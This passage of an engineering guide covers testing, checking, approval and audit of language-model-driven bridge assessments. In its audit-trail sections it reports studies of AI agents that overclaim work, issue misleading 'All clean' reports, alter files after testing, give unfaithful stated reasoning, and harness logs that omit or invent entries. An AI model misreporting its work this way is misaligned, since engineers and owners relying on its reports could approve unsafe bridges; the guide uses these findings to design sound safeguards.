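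Engineers' checks may also get worse as the language model improves. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Tan cites, found that both novices and experts become complacent about automation, and that training alone doesn't prevent it. An engineer who has found nothing wrong in 200 analyses may look less carefully at the next one.

Output checking can replace qualification for unit conversions and other work where code can detect a wrong answer. For the rest, the firm can't qualify the language model by conventional means, but it still needs to know how often the model is wrong.

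### How much a test can prove

The formula used earlier for samples of extracted values, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, also works for n independent test cases without a failure. For 20 cases, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is about 14%. A system that fails on one bridge in seven would still have a 5% chance of passing such a test. A single failure raises the limit considerably:

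| Test cases | Highest plausible failure rate, no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

Many published tests are small. Jeon and colleagues' reliability system was off by more than 50% on two of its 20 problems, so its true rate of such errors could be as high as 28%. Geng and colleagues had no failures in 200 SAP2000 runs, but these were ten runs of each of 20 frames. Repeating a frame shows whether the system is consistent on it but gives little evidence about other frames. The failure rate on a new frame could therefore be as high as about 14%, rather than the 1.5% that 200 different frames would suggest.

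The error rate also depends on whether a case is a single value or a whole analysis. If the language model misreads 1% of values and each analysis uses 50 values, about 39% of analyses will contain at least one misreading, assuming the errors are independent.

These figures hold only if the test cases are a random sample of the real work. Suppose a system never fails on girders with free bearings but fails on 20% of girders with seized ones. A firm tests it on 300 girders with free bearings, finds no failures and reports a failure rate below 1%. If a quarter of the owner's girders have seized bearings, the real rate is 5%. Adding three girders with seized bearings to the test would not help much, because the system would pass all three about half the time. The firm has to test each important type of bridge separately, or not use the system on types it hasn't tested.

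Textbook problems are a particularly poor sample because their descriptions are complete and consistent, unlike most inspection reports, and their answers may have been in the language model's training data.

A long history of use, which IEC 61508 accepts as evidence for tools, has the same weakness. In an example from EL-Sayed, showing that software runs a million hours between failures takes three million hours of use without a failure. A single copy would need 342 years to reach that total, but a popular language model could reach it within days. Hardly any of those hours would involve bridges, though, and nobody would have counted the silent errors.

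For a unique structure, such as a long cable-stayed bridge, there may be no population to sample from. In that case, Tan rules out a statistical guarantee and leaves the decision to a person or to a check of the individual result. An owner with thousands of similar inspection reports is much better placed to get such a guarantee.

Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends partly on what the language model replaces. Tan derives a lower limit for the improvement in the share of correct results:

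improvement ≥ A (h − e − r).

A is the share of results the check accepts. Among accepted cases, h is the error rate of the existing process, e is the share of AI results that break the written rule, and r is the share that satisfy the rule but are wrong. The formula assumes that rejected cases go to a process as good as the existing one.

Suppose the software accepts 80% of corrosion readings and sends the rest to an engineer. If staff misread 2% of the accepted readings, e is 1% and r is 0.5%, the software reduces errors by at least 0.8 × (2 − 1 − 0.5) = 0.4 percentage points. But the accepted readings are probably the easy ones, such as neatly typed tables. If staff misread only 1% of those, the lower limit falls to −0.4 points and the owner can't claim any improvement. Using the staff's error rate on all readings for the comparison would hide this difference.

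### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system tested. For example, the published accuracy of SHM-Agents was measured with GPT-4o, so it doesn't apply when SHM-Agents uses a newer language model, even though the newer model would probably do better.

Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* that slight variations in an instruction can change a language model's output substantially, often in unexpected ways. A firm should therefore treat the wording of its standing instructions as part of the software. IEC 61508-3 already requires developers to qualify each new version of a support tool, and the third edition adds requirements on regression testing (repeating old tests after a change).

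| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Language model, including a new version under the same name | Every task the language model performs |
| Instructions or examples in the prompt | Every task that uses them |
| Stored documents or memory | Tasks that draw on them |
| New tool, or new description of an old one | Choice of tool, and some complete analyses |
| Solver version | Solver benchmarks, and some complete analyses |
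| Design code edition or checking rule | The rule, and earlier results that depended on it |
| New type of bridge or report form | A fresh sample of that type |

A new language model doesn't affect the tests of the solver or the unit checks, because those parts run the same way whatever produced their input. This is a good reason to do as much of the work as possible in ordinary code.

When DNV launched its AI guidance, it warned that each new data point could invalidate a certificate that would normally last three to five years. The warning applies to systems that keep learning while in use. Most language models don't change with each question, but the system around them may. BOMMA stores users' phrases, so it can behave differently a month after its test even if nobody has updated it.

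Rerunning 300 test cases would cost about $230 at the 77 cents a run that Hamdi and colleagues paid for their best pair of agents. The larger expense is an engineer's time to prepare the reference answers. If each takes half a day, 300 of them take 150 working days, but the firm can reuse them to test the next version.

If the firm keeps rewriting its instructions until all 300 cases pass, the cases no longer show how the system performs on new bridges, and the 1% limit no longer holds. The firm should hide some cases from the people who write the instructions and add new cases from recent work.

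A provider may also change a model without clear notice. Running 20 known cases before each batch of analyses would reveal a large drop in quality, since a failure rate of 14% would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. At a failure rate of 2%, they would produce a failure only a third of the time, so the firm still needs the full test whenever it knows something has changed.

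## Who has to check, approve and sign the analysis?

A firm may decide to use a language model because it has tested well, but people still have to take responsibility for each analysis. Britain has detailed rules for trunk-road bridges about who agrees the method, who repeats the work and who signs the analysis. These rules work fairly well for language-model-driven analysis because most of them concern what people must do, whichever software they use.

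### Agreeing the method first

National Highways' *CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) sets out the technical approval procedure for motorways and trunk roads. Most highway authorities use it, each with its own guidance on how and when to apply it, according to Bridge Forum's *DMRB CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures*.

The rules described here are from version 0.2.1 of CG 300, dated February 2025, which by April 2026 was marked "superseded". The Standards for Highways website lists CG 300 among 52 documents amended to match the new edition of National Highways' *Manual of Contract Documents for Highway Works (MCHW)*, published on 30 September 2025. The list links CG 300 only to the manual's part on minor structures, such as lighting columns and masts. The rules for checking bridges are therefore probably much the same, but an engineer should confirm each one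 in the current version before relying on it.

The procedure goes back to the early 1970s, when bridges in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria failed during construction. The British government then decided to keep examining design criteria and methods but not computations, and to require a certificate that somebody independent had checked those. It also introduced the Approval in Principle (AIP), a document that records the agreed basis for a design or assessment. For an existing bridge, the process runs roughly as follows:

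1. The assessor (the organisation responsible for the assessment) writes the AIP. It covers the methods and standards, the existing records, and any assumptions about how to interpret them.
2. The checker, who will later check the assessment, agrees to the AIP and signs it.
3. The technical approval authority, the body that approves such proposals, signs it too.
4. The assessor and the checker do their work, in parallel if they like.
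5. Both sign certificates, which the authority has to accept before any construction work based on the assessment can start.

The authority doesn't review calculations, even if somebody submits them. The assessor and the checker remain fully responsible for their work even after the authority agrees. If a language model models the ends of a girder as fixed when they should rotate freely, the authority might notice if the AIP describes the supports. Otherwise, only the assessor and the checker can catch the error.

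Any deviation from an agreed AIP invalidates it until the authority agrees to a revision. This is awkward for agents, which often change their approach when something fails. If the AIP specifies a linear static analysis with free bearings, and the agent gives the bearings some stiffness to match the model to a load test, the change may be good engineering, but the analysis is no longer approved. The simplest safeguard is to have ordinary code compare the final input file with the supports, loads and methods in the AIP, and stop if they differ.

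National Highways also requires the assessor to ensure that every computer program is accurate and valid for each application. No firm can promise this for a language model in general, but a firm can check the input file for this bridge.

### Four categories of check

| Category | Typical bridge | Who checks | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single span under 5 m | Another engineer, possibly from the same team | Not needed |
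| 1 | Single span from 5 m to just under 20 m, with a skew below 25° | Another engineer, possibly from the same team | Needed, unless the authority agrees that it adds nothing |
| 2 | Anything outside the other categories | A separate team, possibly from the same organisation | Needed, unless the authority agrees that it adds nothing |
| 3 | Complex bridges, for example with a span over 50 m, a suspension system or critical parts that are hard to inspect | A team from another organisation, agreed by the authority | Needed |

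An assessment is given the check category that the original structure would have warranted. The girder in the earlier examples spans exactly 20 metres, so its bridge falls just outside Category 1 and needs a separate check team. If the span were a metre shorter, a colleague on the same team could do the check and might well use the same language model.

The boundaries are not rigid, though, and the authority can require a higher category. Using this power would be sensible when a language model has built the structural model for a Category 1 bridge, at least until the firm has a good record with that type of bridge. A separate team costs little compared with a wrong weight limit.

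A departure is a criterion that differs from the standards listed for the project, or that they don't cover. It usually moves a Category 0 or 1 structure into Category 2. The assessor has to justify the departure, including its drawbacks, and the authority must agree before anyone uses it. Accepting a lower reliability index than the listed standard requires would clearly be a departure. It is less clear whether using a language model counts, because the definition concerns criteria, not tools, so the assessor should raise it with the authority when they discuss the AIP.

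Whatever the category, the checker's structural models and analysis must be independent of the assessor's, and the two may not exchange calculation sheets. They may consult each other to make sure their results are comparable. This exception is reasonable because it can reveal that one side has used the wrong edition of a code, but it can also undermine the check. If the checker gets 500 kN·m, hears that the assessor got 167, and then finds a reason to model the girder's ends as fixed, the two results will agree and both will be wrong. The checker and assessor should record their results before they talk, and the reason for any later change.

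CG 300 requires independent models but doesn't explicitly mention separate software. IStructE reads Categories 2 and 3 as requiring independent tools as well, so it wants the checker to avoid the designer's language model. An owner who wants independent tools should require them in the contract, because the wording of CG 300 may not be enough to enforce this.

There is a bigger gap before the procedure starts, because deterioration leads to a formal assessment only if somebody decides it is serious enough. If a language model misreads 0.45 inches of corrosion as 0.45 mm while sorting inspection reports, nobody may order an assessment of that girder, and there will then be no AIP, checker or certificate. An owner who uses a language model for this sorting therefore needs an engineer to check a sample of the bridges it passes as sound, as well as the ones it flags.

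### What the signatures declare

Under CG 300, the team leader, who must be chartered or equivalent, and a senior representative sign for each organisation. They declare that the work is complete and that the organisation has used due professional skill and care. One organisation has to take responsibility for the whole assessment, even if specialists did parts of it, so nobody can leave responsibility for the corrosion data with the supplier of an AI tool.

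If the assessed capacity is too low for current traffic, the assessor must tell the authority and agree on what to do before submitting the certificates. Once the authority accepts the certificates, they go into the road owner's structures management system, along with data such as the assessed capacity.

IStructE offers a certificate with *Calculation models*, its guide to engineering software, published on 15 May 2026. The guide covers hand calculations, finite element analysis and automated design in one framework. On the certificate, the designer declares that they have checked their own calculations, that the calculations meet the acceptance criteria, and that a technical manager has reviewed both the calculations and the document describing the model. The checker declares, among other things, that the data are accurate, complete and appropriate.

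IStructE distinguishes four levels of checking on the certificate. The last column shows how a check at each level might deal with a girder whose ends the language model has wrongly modelled as fixed.

| Level | What the checker does | Would it find the fixed ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Confirms that the required analyses exist and the design complies with the codes | Probably not |
| Spot checks | Looks at key elements whose failure could endanger life | Only if the checker picks this girder |
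| Basic | Looks for ways the structure could collapse or suffer major damage | Perhaps |
| Full detail | Checks every element and all aspects of the analysis | It should |

An owner should therefore look at the level of checking before looking at who signed. A process check may be adequate for a lighting column, but it gives very little evidence about whether a girder can carry a 400 kN truck. Spot checks can work well, provided the engineer chooses which elements to check. If an agent chooses them, the check has the same weakness as the computer's search for critical locations on Sleipner A.

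### What engineers disclose about the language model

IStructE holds the person who used the language model responsible for the quality of the work, and wants the checker to treat that work like a graduate's. Holding the user responsible is sensible, but the comparison with a graduate is a slightly misleading guide to checking. A graduate who doesn't understand a bearing will often hesitate or ask, whereas a language model may describe the wrong support fluently and confidently. The checker therefore has to look at the support itself, however convincing the explanation.

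For Category 2 and 3 checks, IStructE wants a handover record of the language model. This record should also give the model's exact version and the tasks it performed, because "We used an AI assistant" could mean that the model corrected the grammar or that it chose the boundary conditions.

IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* tells firms to be upfront about what they use AI for and what project information their systems collect, and to give clients and other parties a copy of their AI policy. Firms should have a senior engineer review any design that AI produces and make sure their engineers understand how the tools produce their results. They also need a way for staff to report safety concerns, perhaps anonymously, and a way to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects it may have affected. Tracing is important for bridges because a firm that finds a unit error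 in its extraction software could have to reopen hundreds of assessments.

In the same guidance, IStructE suggests not using AI tools that store project information in a single database when working on main road or motorway bridges, among other sensitive structures, to limit the damage from hacking. This would rule out much of the work described so far, though it doesn't imply that the calculations would be less accurate. A model that runs entirely inside the firm would reduce the risk, but the database could still be stolen. For a trunk-road bridge, the firm should agree with the owner whether such tools can be used before uploading any drawings.

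The guidance also warns that AI may deskill younger engineers by taking over work that graduates used to do, and suggests keeping the tools from the most junior staff until they understand the process. *An ethical framework for AI in structural engineering* (Wala, 2025) also lists the erosion of judgement and technical skills as a risk, but treats professional judgement as the primary safeguard. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean the safeguard could weaken just as firms come to depend on it. A firm that wants competent checkers in 2036 therefore has to let its graduates analyse some bridges by hand now.

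### The American rules

The United States has no direct equivalent of the AIP for assessing existing bridges. The federal National Bridge Inspection Standards require a registered professional engineer to calculate or directly supervise each load rating, which measures how much traffic a bridge can safely carry. Someone other than the person who did the calculations must do the quality reviews. This is closer to a Category 1 check than a Category 3 check, although states and owners can ask for more. The current version dates from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, and applies whatever tool the engineer uses.

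The regulation also sets deadlines. If an inspection finds a change that affects the load rating, the new rating is due within three months. If the rating shows that the bridge needs a weight limit, the signs must go up within 30 days. The owner must close a bridge that can't carry at least 3 US tons.

For the calculation itself, the regulation refers to AASHTO's *Manual for Bridge Evaluation*. Leaving out the safety factors and the allowance for bouncing wheels, the rating factor is

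RF = (C − D)/L,

where C is the capacity, D the effect of the dead load and L the effect of the truck. If RF is at least 1, the truck can cross. If RF is between 0.3 and 1, the manual suggests a weight limit of W(RF − 0.3)/0.7 for a truck of weight W, and below 0.3 that type of truck should stay off the span altogether. For the corroded girder and the 400 kN truck (about 41 tonnes), this gives:

| What the analysis contains | RF | Weight limit |
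|---|---|---|
| Correct corrosion depth and the new asphalt | 0.63 | 19 tonnes |
| Correct corrosion depth, asphalt missing | 0.70 | 23 tonnes |
| Corrosion misread as 0.45 mm, asphalt missing | 1.04 | None |

A real rating would give lower limits in all three cases. How much work the engineer did before applying the seal matters, because the seal would look the same in each case.

American licensing law handles this through "responsible charge". The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, the association of state licensing boards, defines the term as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. An engineer who only reads the summary of an agent's finished report would struggle to show either. An engineer who sets the supports and loads, reviews the input file and can explain the result has a much better case, even if the language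 model wrote every line of code.

The professional societies apply the same idea to AI. ASCE stated in a 2024 policy that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a professional engineer's training, experience and judgement. In a case that year, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers concluded that an engineer who gave AI-assisted plans only a cursory review had failed to maintain responsible charge. Neither position specifies how much checking is enough.

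### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU AI Act places extra obligations, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on high-risk AI systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic and certain other infrastructure. According to the Act's recitals, safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, as systems that monitor water pressure do.

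An office analysis that advises an engineer on a weight limit probably falls outside this category, since it doesn't operate the road and a person decides whether to act on the result. A system like BOMMA would come closer if its early warnings closed the bridge automatically, because a missed warning could then directly endanger drivers. A system whose recommendations the owner always follows without much thought falls between these two. The provider might call it advisory, but that would be hard to defend if nobody ever questioned the output.

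The Act also exempts some systems in the listed categories, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. A system that extracts corrosion depths from reports might qualify, but one that recommends keeping a bridge open would be much less likely to qualify.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these obligations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Firms working on European bridges should check the date in the current consolidated text. They should also get legal advice on any system that issues live warnings, because the Act's wording is open to interpretation.

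### The Florida bridge that passed its peer review

On 15 March 2018, a new concrete footbridge at Florida International University in Miami collapsed onto the road below and killed six people. A separate firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design, built its own finite element model and certified the plans, which is the kind of check that CG 300 requires for Category 3.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had greatly underestimated the load on the joint that failed and had overestimated the joint's strength. According to the NTSB, the inadequate peer review contributed to the collapse because it didn't detect these errors.

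Louis Berger, the reviewer, had modelled the finished two-span bridge. It didn't analyse the stages of construction, and the main span was standing on its own when it fell. It also didn't check the joints between the truss members, and one of those joints failed. Its calculations could therefore have been correct and still have missed the problem.

Money and time were part of the reason. Louis Berger first proposed a fee of $110,000 and ten weeks, but agreed to $61,000 and seven weeks after negotiating with FIGG, the designer whose work it was checking. Louis Berger also lacked the state's qualification for this kind of review.

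CG 300 would have addressed part of this, because the authority has to agree to a Category 3 checker based on relevant experience and competence. However, the designer or assessor still proposes the checker, and a competent firm can do a poor review if it has too little time. An owner can reduce this risk by hiring the checker directly, or at least approving the scope and hours. The scope should list what the checker will leave out, since "independent peer review" would have sounded complete to anyone who didn't know about the joints.

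The deaths could also have been prevented after the review. Cracks had appeared at the joint before the collapse, and the NTSB found that they were more than 40 times larger than engineers commonly accept. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG told a project meeting that the cracks posed no safety concern. Nobody closed the road, and the bridge fell while workers were tightening steel rods in the cracked part. Several organisations could have stopped the work, but all of them trusted the designer's calculations over the cracks they could see. An owner would make the same mistake by trusting a plausible AI report over a worried inspector.

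### Reviewers who see the answer first

Reviewers may do worse when a computer has already given them an answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 27 radiologists, who rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

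The effect should be weaker for the arithmetic in a bridge analysis than for reading X-rays, because an engineer can recalculate a bending moment, while a radiologist mostly has to rely on judgement. It may be just as strong for questions such as whether an old bearing still turns, which detail category suits a weld or whether a crack looks serious, and these are the judgements on which language models most need checking.

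Experience helped in this study, but even the experts were still quite susceptible. Telling engineers to be more careful is unlikely to solve the problem either, given the earlier finding that training alone doesn't prevent complacency. It would be better for the checker to write down the supports, the loads and a rough expected moment before opening the report, so that the language model's answer can't influence what they write. The rule in CG 300 against exchanging calculation sheets has much the same effect, although it was intended for human designers.

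A firm can also measure how well its checkers work by occasionally giving them an analysis with a known error, such as a girder wrongly modelled with fixed ends. If a checker approves it, no harm is done, and the firm learns of a weakness in its checking that signed certificates would not have revealed. The checkers should know that the firm does this, but not when, and somebody has to make sure that the faulty analysis never reaches an owner.

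### What a reviewer needs

Time is probably the hardest thing for a checker to get. The Miami system writes models for three structural programs in about two minutes, while a proper independent model may take an engineer days. An owner who pays for AI to save money will be tempted to shorten the review as well, so the checker's fee and deadline should depend on the bridge and the decision, not on how long the analysis took. If the budget covers only part of the work, the checker should say so on the certificate or turn the job down.

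The reviewer has to be competent in the type of structure and the method of analysis, which for the earlier examples means steel bridges, reliability analysis and fatigue. One engineer may not know all three well enough, but CG 300 allows a team of specialists to do the check under one leader. Someone on the team should also know the typical errors of language models. These are the easiest part to teach, whereas a language-model expert who has never assessed a bridge would take years to become a useful checker.

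Besides the results, the reviewer needs the original inspection reports and drawings, a solver input file that opens and runs, and a way to question the people who inspected the bridge. A supplier may refuse on commercial grounds to reveal its prompts or which language model it used. The reviewer can manage without the prompts, because the input file shows what the solver analysed, but still needs the name of the language model.

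Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse. Under CG 300, a disagreement that the assessor and the checker can't resolve goes straight to the approval authority, so the assessor can't overrule the checker. An owner who works outside that system should name someone to settle such disagreements before the analysis starts. The reviewer should also be able to ask for a temporary weight limit or closure without first proving that the analysis is wrong, since that could take weeks while trucks keep crossing the bridge.

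## What must be recorded so that someone else can audit the analysis?

A reviewer can check only what the original team kept, so the analysis needs an audit trail, a record that lets another engineer trace a result back to its inputs, software versions, checks and human decisions. An engineer who reopens the assessment in ten years will also depend on this record, because the team will have moved on and the language model may no longer exist.

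An auditor may want to trace the result, recompute it or understand the choices behind it. The 19-tonne weight limit for the corroded girder with the new asphalt illustrates how these three tasks differ.

Tracing means following the 19 tonnes back through the rating factor of 0.63, the capacity of 1,900 kN·m and the 18.6 mm of remaining flange to the words "0.45 in" in the inspection report. The record needs a link from each step to the one before it and a copy of every source, but the auditor doesn't have to run any software.

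Recomputing takes the solver's input file, every other file it loads and the right version of the solver. It doesn't take the language model.

To understand why somebody chose to model the bearings as free, an auditor needs a written reason, the evidence for it and the alternatives the team rejected. This reasoning is the hardest part to record, because a language model can produce a convincing reason for almost any choice.

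An analysis can have a complete audit trail and still be wrong. If the input file wrongly treats the girder's ends as fixed against rotation, an auditor can trace and recompute the bending moment and get the same wrong value. The UK government's *Quality Assurance Guidance for models* (2025), which its energy department wrote for policy models, likewise says that passing an audit depends more on having followed the right process than on proving the model correct.

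### A record for one girder

The file names, dates and shortened hashes in this example are illustrative. A hash is a fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question and use | The decision, and any uses to exclude | Can girder 3 carry a 400 kN truck? For a weight limit, not for fatigue |
| Source data | Each file, its hash and the passage used | Inspection report, p. 14, "0.45 in", hash 7be1…; maintenance log, 50 mm asphalt, hash c20a…; drawing 12, bearings, hash 93f4… |
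| Language model | Exact name, provider and date | claude-opus-5-5, Anthropic's own service, 2 December 2026 |
| Instructions and settings | Standing instructions, the request and all settings | Instruction file 14, hash 5d08…; the service accepts no temperature setting |
| Tool calls | Every call, with its input and full response | 41 calls, log hash e6b2… |
| Generated code | Every version | girder3.py, versions 1 to 3 |
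| Solver | Name, version and type of analysis | OpenSeesPy 3.7.1, linear static |
| Raw output | The solver's own files | Run 3: dead-load moment 650 kN·m, truck moment 2,000 kN·m, hash 0a9c… |
| Failed runs | Each one, with the reason | Run 1 stopped: no supports. Run 2 finished but failed the deflection check: 6 mm instead of 32 mm |
| Checks | Expected value, tolerance and result | Dead-load reactions 260 kN ± 1%: 260.0. Dead-load deflection 32 mm ± 5%: 32.1 |
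| Human changes | Who changed what, when and why | After run 2, the assessor changed both ends from fixed to free, based on drawing 12 and a site visit |
| Approvals | Who approved which files | Assessor and checker, 4 December, file list with hash b3d7… |

Software can fill in most of this automatically, especially in a system like Jeon and colleagues', whose agents already pass on their work in fixed fields. IStructE's guidance on scripts covers several of the same items, recommending that scripts log the key steps, name the software, version and solver type, and return results with their units and references. It also warns that a checker may have to read the script years later, when the author is no longer available.

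The software must log the tool calls itself, because agents' own accounts of their work are unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent reported "All clean" based on a line that showed only that a check had finished.

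Each tool's full response needs to be recorded because an agent often reads a shortened version. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) warns that the text a tool passes to a language model can leave out the fact that a list was cut short or a value was estimated. Suppose a search of the maintenance log returns only the first ten entries, and the eleventh records new asphalt. An auditor who sees only those ten entries can't tell why the model missed the asphalt.

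Failed runs belong in the record partly because an agent could try many sets of assumptions and report only the one in which the girder passes.

### Linking each number to its run

The record must show which file each reported number came from, because saving all the files isn't enough to make the numbers traceable. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers in 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A similar error on the girder would be to report a deflection of 6 mm from run 2 as the result of another run. Searching the files for "6 mm" would seem to confirm it. In the study, such a search accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

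Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that compares the words around a number with the possible sources. Of the 85 numbers it certified, people could trace 78. However, it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and people could trace most of the rest too. It's easier to record each number's source at the start, by having ordinary code copy each result into the report with its run number.

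PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes such links using entities (pieces of data), activities and agents, which include people and organisations. For example, run 3 is an activity that used girder3.py and generated the output file, and the assessor is the agent responsible for the run. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover prompts, calls to language models, tool runs and responses.

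A firm can also use such a record to find every assessment affected by an error, for example a unit error in its extraction software. Souza and colleagues have demonstrated the system only on an experimental workflow for 3D-printing metal. A table is enough for one girder, but a firm with hundreds of assessments would probably benefit from PROV.

### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

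If an auditor sends the language model the same prompt again and gets a different answer, that proves little, because language models normally choose each token partly at random. Some services let users set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. Newer Claude models reject this setting, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page.

Even at temperature zero, a model's answers to the same prompt can vary because of rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, so the order of additions affects the result. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change that order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different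 answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

When the lab used code that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this code took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, which is open-source software for running language models. A firm that hosts its own model can therefore use this option.

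The firm would also have to keep the same hardware and number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results at temperature zero can change with the type and number of graphics processors. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues ran small models in two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware, and the text differed between formats for 49–100% of prompts.

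Outputs with different text can still give the same result. For one of Du and colleagues' models, the programs written in the two formats were identical only 26.2% of the time, but both passed or both failed their tests 97.6% of the time. On school mathematics problems, though, the same model switched between a right and a wrong answer on 19% of prompts.

Providers also retire hosted models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name, and requests to it now fail. OpenAI stops accepting standard requests to a model after its shutdown date. For the August 2025 version of GPT-5, that date is 11 December 2026, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

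Models with downloadable weights are less vulnerable to withdrawal because more than one host can run them. When one host withdrew DeepSeek V4 Flash during the research for *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the researchers finished their runs on other hosts. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again, but it gives no date. A record that someone may need in 2036 therefore has to be usable without the language model.

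### Repeating the solver run

An auditor with girder3.py, the files it loads and the same version of OpenSeesPy should get the same moments, 650 and 2,000 kN·m. The last few digits may differ on another computer, so the auditor also needs a tolerance. The record of a Monte Carlo analysis should include the random seed, which is the starting value for generating the random numbers. Without it, the auditor will get a slightly different failure probability.

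The solver may not install on a computer in 2046. A container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs, postpones this problem, but commercial software may still need a licence that nobody can renew. The record should also list the nodes, supports, loads and section properties in plain text, so that an engineer can enter them in another program. For a single simply supported girder under uniform load, the auditor could calculate the maximum bending moment, wL²/8, by hand.

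### Signing the file that passed the checks

None of this helps if the approved file is not the one that was tested. Of the 249 wrong submissions in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the agent had changed 15 (6.0%) after its last test. Fourteen of the 15 came from a setup that accepted a submission if the most recent program had run without an error, but did not check that this was the program submitted. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final file worked in both development cases, but it had never run that version of the file.

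Hashes can prevent this. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into 64 characters. If someone changes "in" to "mm" in the corrosion data, nearly all of these characters will change. A firm could use hashes as follows:

1. Software lists every file in the analysis with its hash, and calculates a hash for the list itself.
2. The checks run on exactly those files, and the check log stores the list's hash.
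3. The assessor and the checker put that hash on the certificates they sign.
4. Before the result goes to the owner, software recalculates the hashes and stops if any of them differ.

The list has to include the files that the input file loads, such as a table of section properties. Otherwise somebody could change the girder's flange thickness without changing the hash of girder3.py.

A hash shows that something has changed, but not what. Version control software such as Git stores every version with its author, date and a comment, and can show the differences between them. The UK government guidance suggests that the version history may need to be separate from the log of runs, which makes sense because one version of a model may have many runs. Even correcting a comment creates a new hash and means repeating the automatic checks, but these usually take only minutes.

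### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

The language model might write that it treated the girder's ends as free to rotate because drawing 12 shows bearings that allow this. It could give the same explanation even if it had chosen those supports because most textbook girders have them.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. In one set of tests, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

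One study looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on memorised patterns for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to do the task. A model probably needs written working for a long calculation of section properties. It can choose a support without any, so its explanation for that choice deserves less trust.

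An engineer can test a stated reason by changing the input and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", the model made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names had caused the mistake. For the girder, the engineer could remove the bearing detail from the drawing and repeat the request 30 times. If the model still chose free ends every time, the detail probably didn't determine that choice. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' system cost about $1–2, but nobody can run one after the provider has retired the model.

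For most assessments, the auditor needs to know only whether free ends are right for this bridge, not why the model chose them. The record should therefore support the choice with evidence a person has checked, such as drawing 12 and the site visit. The UK government guidance also recommends documenting which methods the analysts considered. The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping because it may reveal an obvious mistake, such as a reference to the wrong drawing. Barez and colleagues also support using such reasoning for communication and monitoring.

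### Tampering and very long logs

The software that runs an agent usually also writes the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 such programs and found none whose log an outsider could check without trusting the program. One possible safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so that later changes break the chain. But when Dai and colleagues made one program omit or invent entries while writing its log, the chain was still valid in all 28 runs. A valid chain therefore doesn't show that the log was accurate when it was written.

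Gaps in logs also occur without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used program, omitted tool calls the model had made, with nothing to show that they were missing.

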